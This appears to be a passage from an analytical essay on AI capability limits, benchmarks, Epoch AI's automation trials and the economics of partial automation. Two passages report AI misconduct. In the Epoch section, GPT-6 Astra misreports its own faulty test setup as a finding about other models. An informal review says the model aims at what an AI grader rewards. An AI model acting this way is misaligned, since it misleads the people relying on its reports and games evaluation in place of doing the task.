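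Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, but he thought it would come from new research. His own company is based on that view.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects language models more completely. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that people learn how the world works mostly by watching it and acting in it, and that text leaves most of this out. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He wants systems that learn from video and plan by predicting the consequences of their actions.

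LeCun has also argued that a model's mistakes compound as it writes, but this is less convincing now that agents correct many of their own errors. His argument about the physical world is stronger, because a bigger pretraining run on text can't supply experience that nobody wrote down.

Patel thinks the main missing ability is learning on the job. He compares working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before release, so a correction lasts only while it stays in the model's context or notes. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make many small improvements. If he is right, each turn of the crank would produce a model that starts out more capable but still improves little over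 a year in the job.

### What happened to earlier lists

Believers in scaling reply that models have gone on to acquire abilities that sceptics said were missing. In January 2022, LeCun said that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Everyone knows this, but he believed no text explained it. Fourteen months later, GPT-4 could answer such questions.

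Hallucination was central to Gary Marcus's case in 2024. By November 2026, Ethan Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, that the gaps in Anthropic's newest model were no longer hallucinations or simple errors. He gave Fable 5.2 a small keyboard for which he could find no public programming instructions. It read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights and knob, and wrote six games for it.

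Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, which he defines as matching most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He points out that this excludes physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs, and that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

Barnett's 2023 list included general-purpose robotics, where he saw little impressive progress. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and beat most systems built specifically to control robots. The result is surprising for a general model, but Barnett had warned that skills learned in simulation may transfer poorly to real robots.

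Models can now also work unattended for more than a week. Epoch AI ran a model for 19 days without human help on one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, its programming benchmark. The best model still solved only 56% of the benchmark's tasks. In Anthropic's own demonstration, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop.

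The abilities on the newer lists are harder to test. One partial test of generalisation is the strategy game *Slay the Spire 2*. It came out in 2026, so models' training data covers it less than the decade-old original. Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the hardest setting, while top human players win about 95%. Astra does more than recall old strategies, but it remains far behind people who have had time to learn the game.

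None of these results shows a model improving at a job over months. Mollick's model learned to use the keyboard within one task, which is different from retaining what it learned and getting better at the next hundred tasks.

The record therefore supports optimism about AI more strongly than optimism about scale alone. Between LeCun's example and the models of 2026, developers added reasoning, tools and far more reinforcement learning, and some of the new abilities came from those changes. Sceptics who said that models would never learn to do something were often wrong, but those who said that bigger pretraining runs wouldn't be enough may have been right.

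### High scores, unfinished work

Epoch AI has tested how far benchmark scores carry over to ordinary work by trying to automate its own staff's work. In an earlier attempt, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Anson Ho gave AI agents a few of his own tasks. The agents failed all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

In October 2026 the institute tried again with six models and 11 tasks, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

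Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the job is 65% automated. The models may have met the easier requirements, and a person would still have to find and fix the faults. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

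Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for two newer models and four others. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

These are small tests at one unusual organisation, and a new employee might also fail some of the tasks on their first day. Most people would improve with feedback, which a single-attempt test can't measure. The tests also show how quickly models can become good enough at a task. Hong and her colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

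Another test shows the same difference between partial success and finished work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks from several-week projects. Models must find what they need in thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model reached 50%.

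Small gains on each criterion could change this quickly, as they do over the steps of a long task. If a task has 20 independent criteria, a model that meets each one 84% of the time meets all 20 on 3% of tasks, while a model that meets each one 97% of the time meets all 20 on more than half.

AI agents are already completing more freelance projects successfully. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports on the Remote Labor Index, which contains 240 paid projects worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept each result. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months, though the best agent still fails on 84% of the projects.

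Developers' own results look better, partly because they measure different things. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day Hong's report came out. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a professional-work test that gives partial credit. On a test of analysing spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly five times out of five. Both results can be accurate even if the model isn't ready to replace an analyst, who also has to decide what question to ask.

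Early users noticed a similar weakness. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a model with "very high intelligence" but "very low wisdom". The model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and it seems to aim at whatever an AI grader would reward. These reports are informal, but they fit Sutskever's complaint about training for tests.

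Research adds a further difficulty because it requires recognising which results are worth having. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both case studies. A check on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two cases can't establish a general rate, and both models are now out of date, but the agents failed at the research even though they succeeded at the programming, which benchmarks measure best.

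### The work that remains

Economists point out that even if AI passed the employee standard on most tasks, the remaining tasks would limit total output. If a job takes people 100 hours and AI takes over 80 of them, people still have to do the other 20. If they spend all their time on that remaining work, they can finish five jobs in the time one used to take. Output rises fivefold, and making the AI better at its 80% doesn't raise it further.

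More generally, if AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as productive and leaves the rest unchanged, output grows by at most

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

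If AI speeds up 80% of the work, a 50-fold speed-up multiplies output by 4.6 and a 100-fold speed-up multiplies it by 4.8, so the difference between Schmidt's two totals is almost irrelevant. Extending AI to another 15% of the work would raise output far more than doubling its speed on the first 80%.

Software already shows a similar pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). One possible explanation is that coding makes up only about 36% of the work behind a release. Making that share 2.8 times as fast, with nothing else changed, would raise releases by 30%. The rest of the work could include deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. The extra activity could also have produced longer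 or less useful code. The flat downloads suggest that demand for new software is limited too.

The real gain could be smaller or larger than fivefold. It could be smaller because the figure assumes that people whose work AI takes over can move to the tasks that remain, and that customers want five times as much of the final product. A radiologist, for example, can't immediately become an electrician. It could be larger because the formula assumes that the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, when firms could redesign their products to use less of the scarce human work and customers could buy more of whatever AI makes cheap.

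Whether a fivefold rise would be transformative depends on how long it takes. Over six years, it means growth of about 30% a year, which roughly meets Barnett's first condition. Over twenty years, it means about 8% a year, close to what China achieved for several decades.

Barnett believes that automating intellectual work alone could raise economic growth many times over. He cites an estimate that people could do nearly 40% of American jobs entirely from home. If AI did 40% of all work for free and nothing else changed, output would rise by at most two thirds, or about 5% a year over a decade. His larger forecast depends on what the AI workers would invent. A useful idea can spread to every firm at once, and an AI workforce can grow as fast as factories make chips, so research might then automate physical work as well.

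The economists' limit applies only while the list of human tasks stays fixed. If AI research produces capable robots, the share of work that AI can do might rise from 40% to 80% and then 95%, which would raise the ceiling from 1.7 times to 5 and then 20. Building the robots, factories and power stations would still take time, and some tasks may remain with people because of law or preference.
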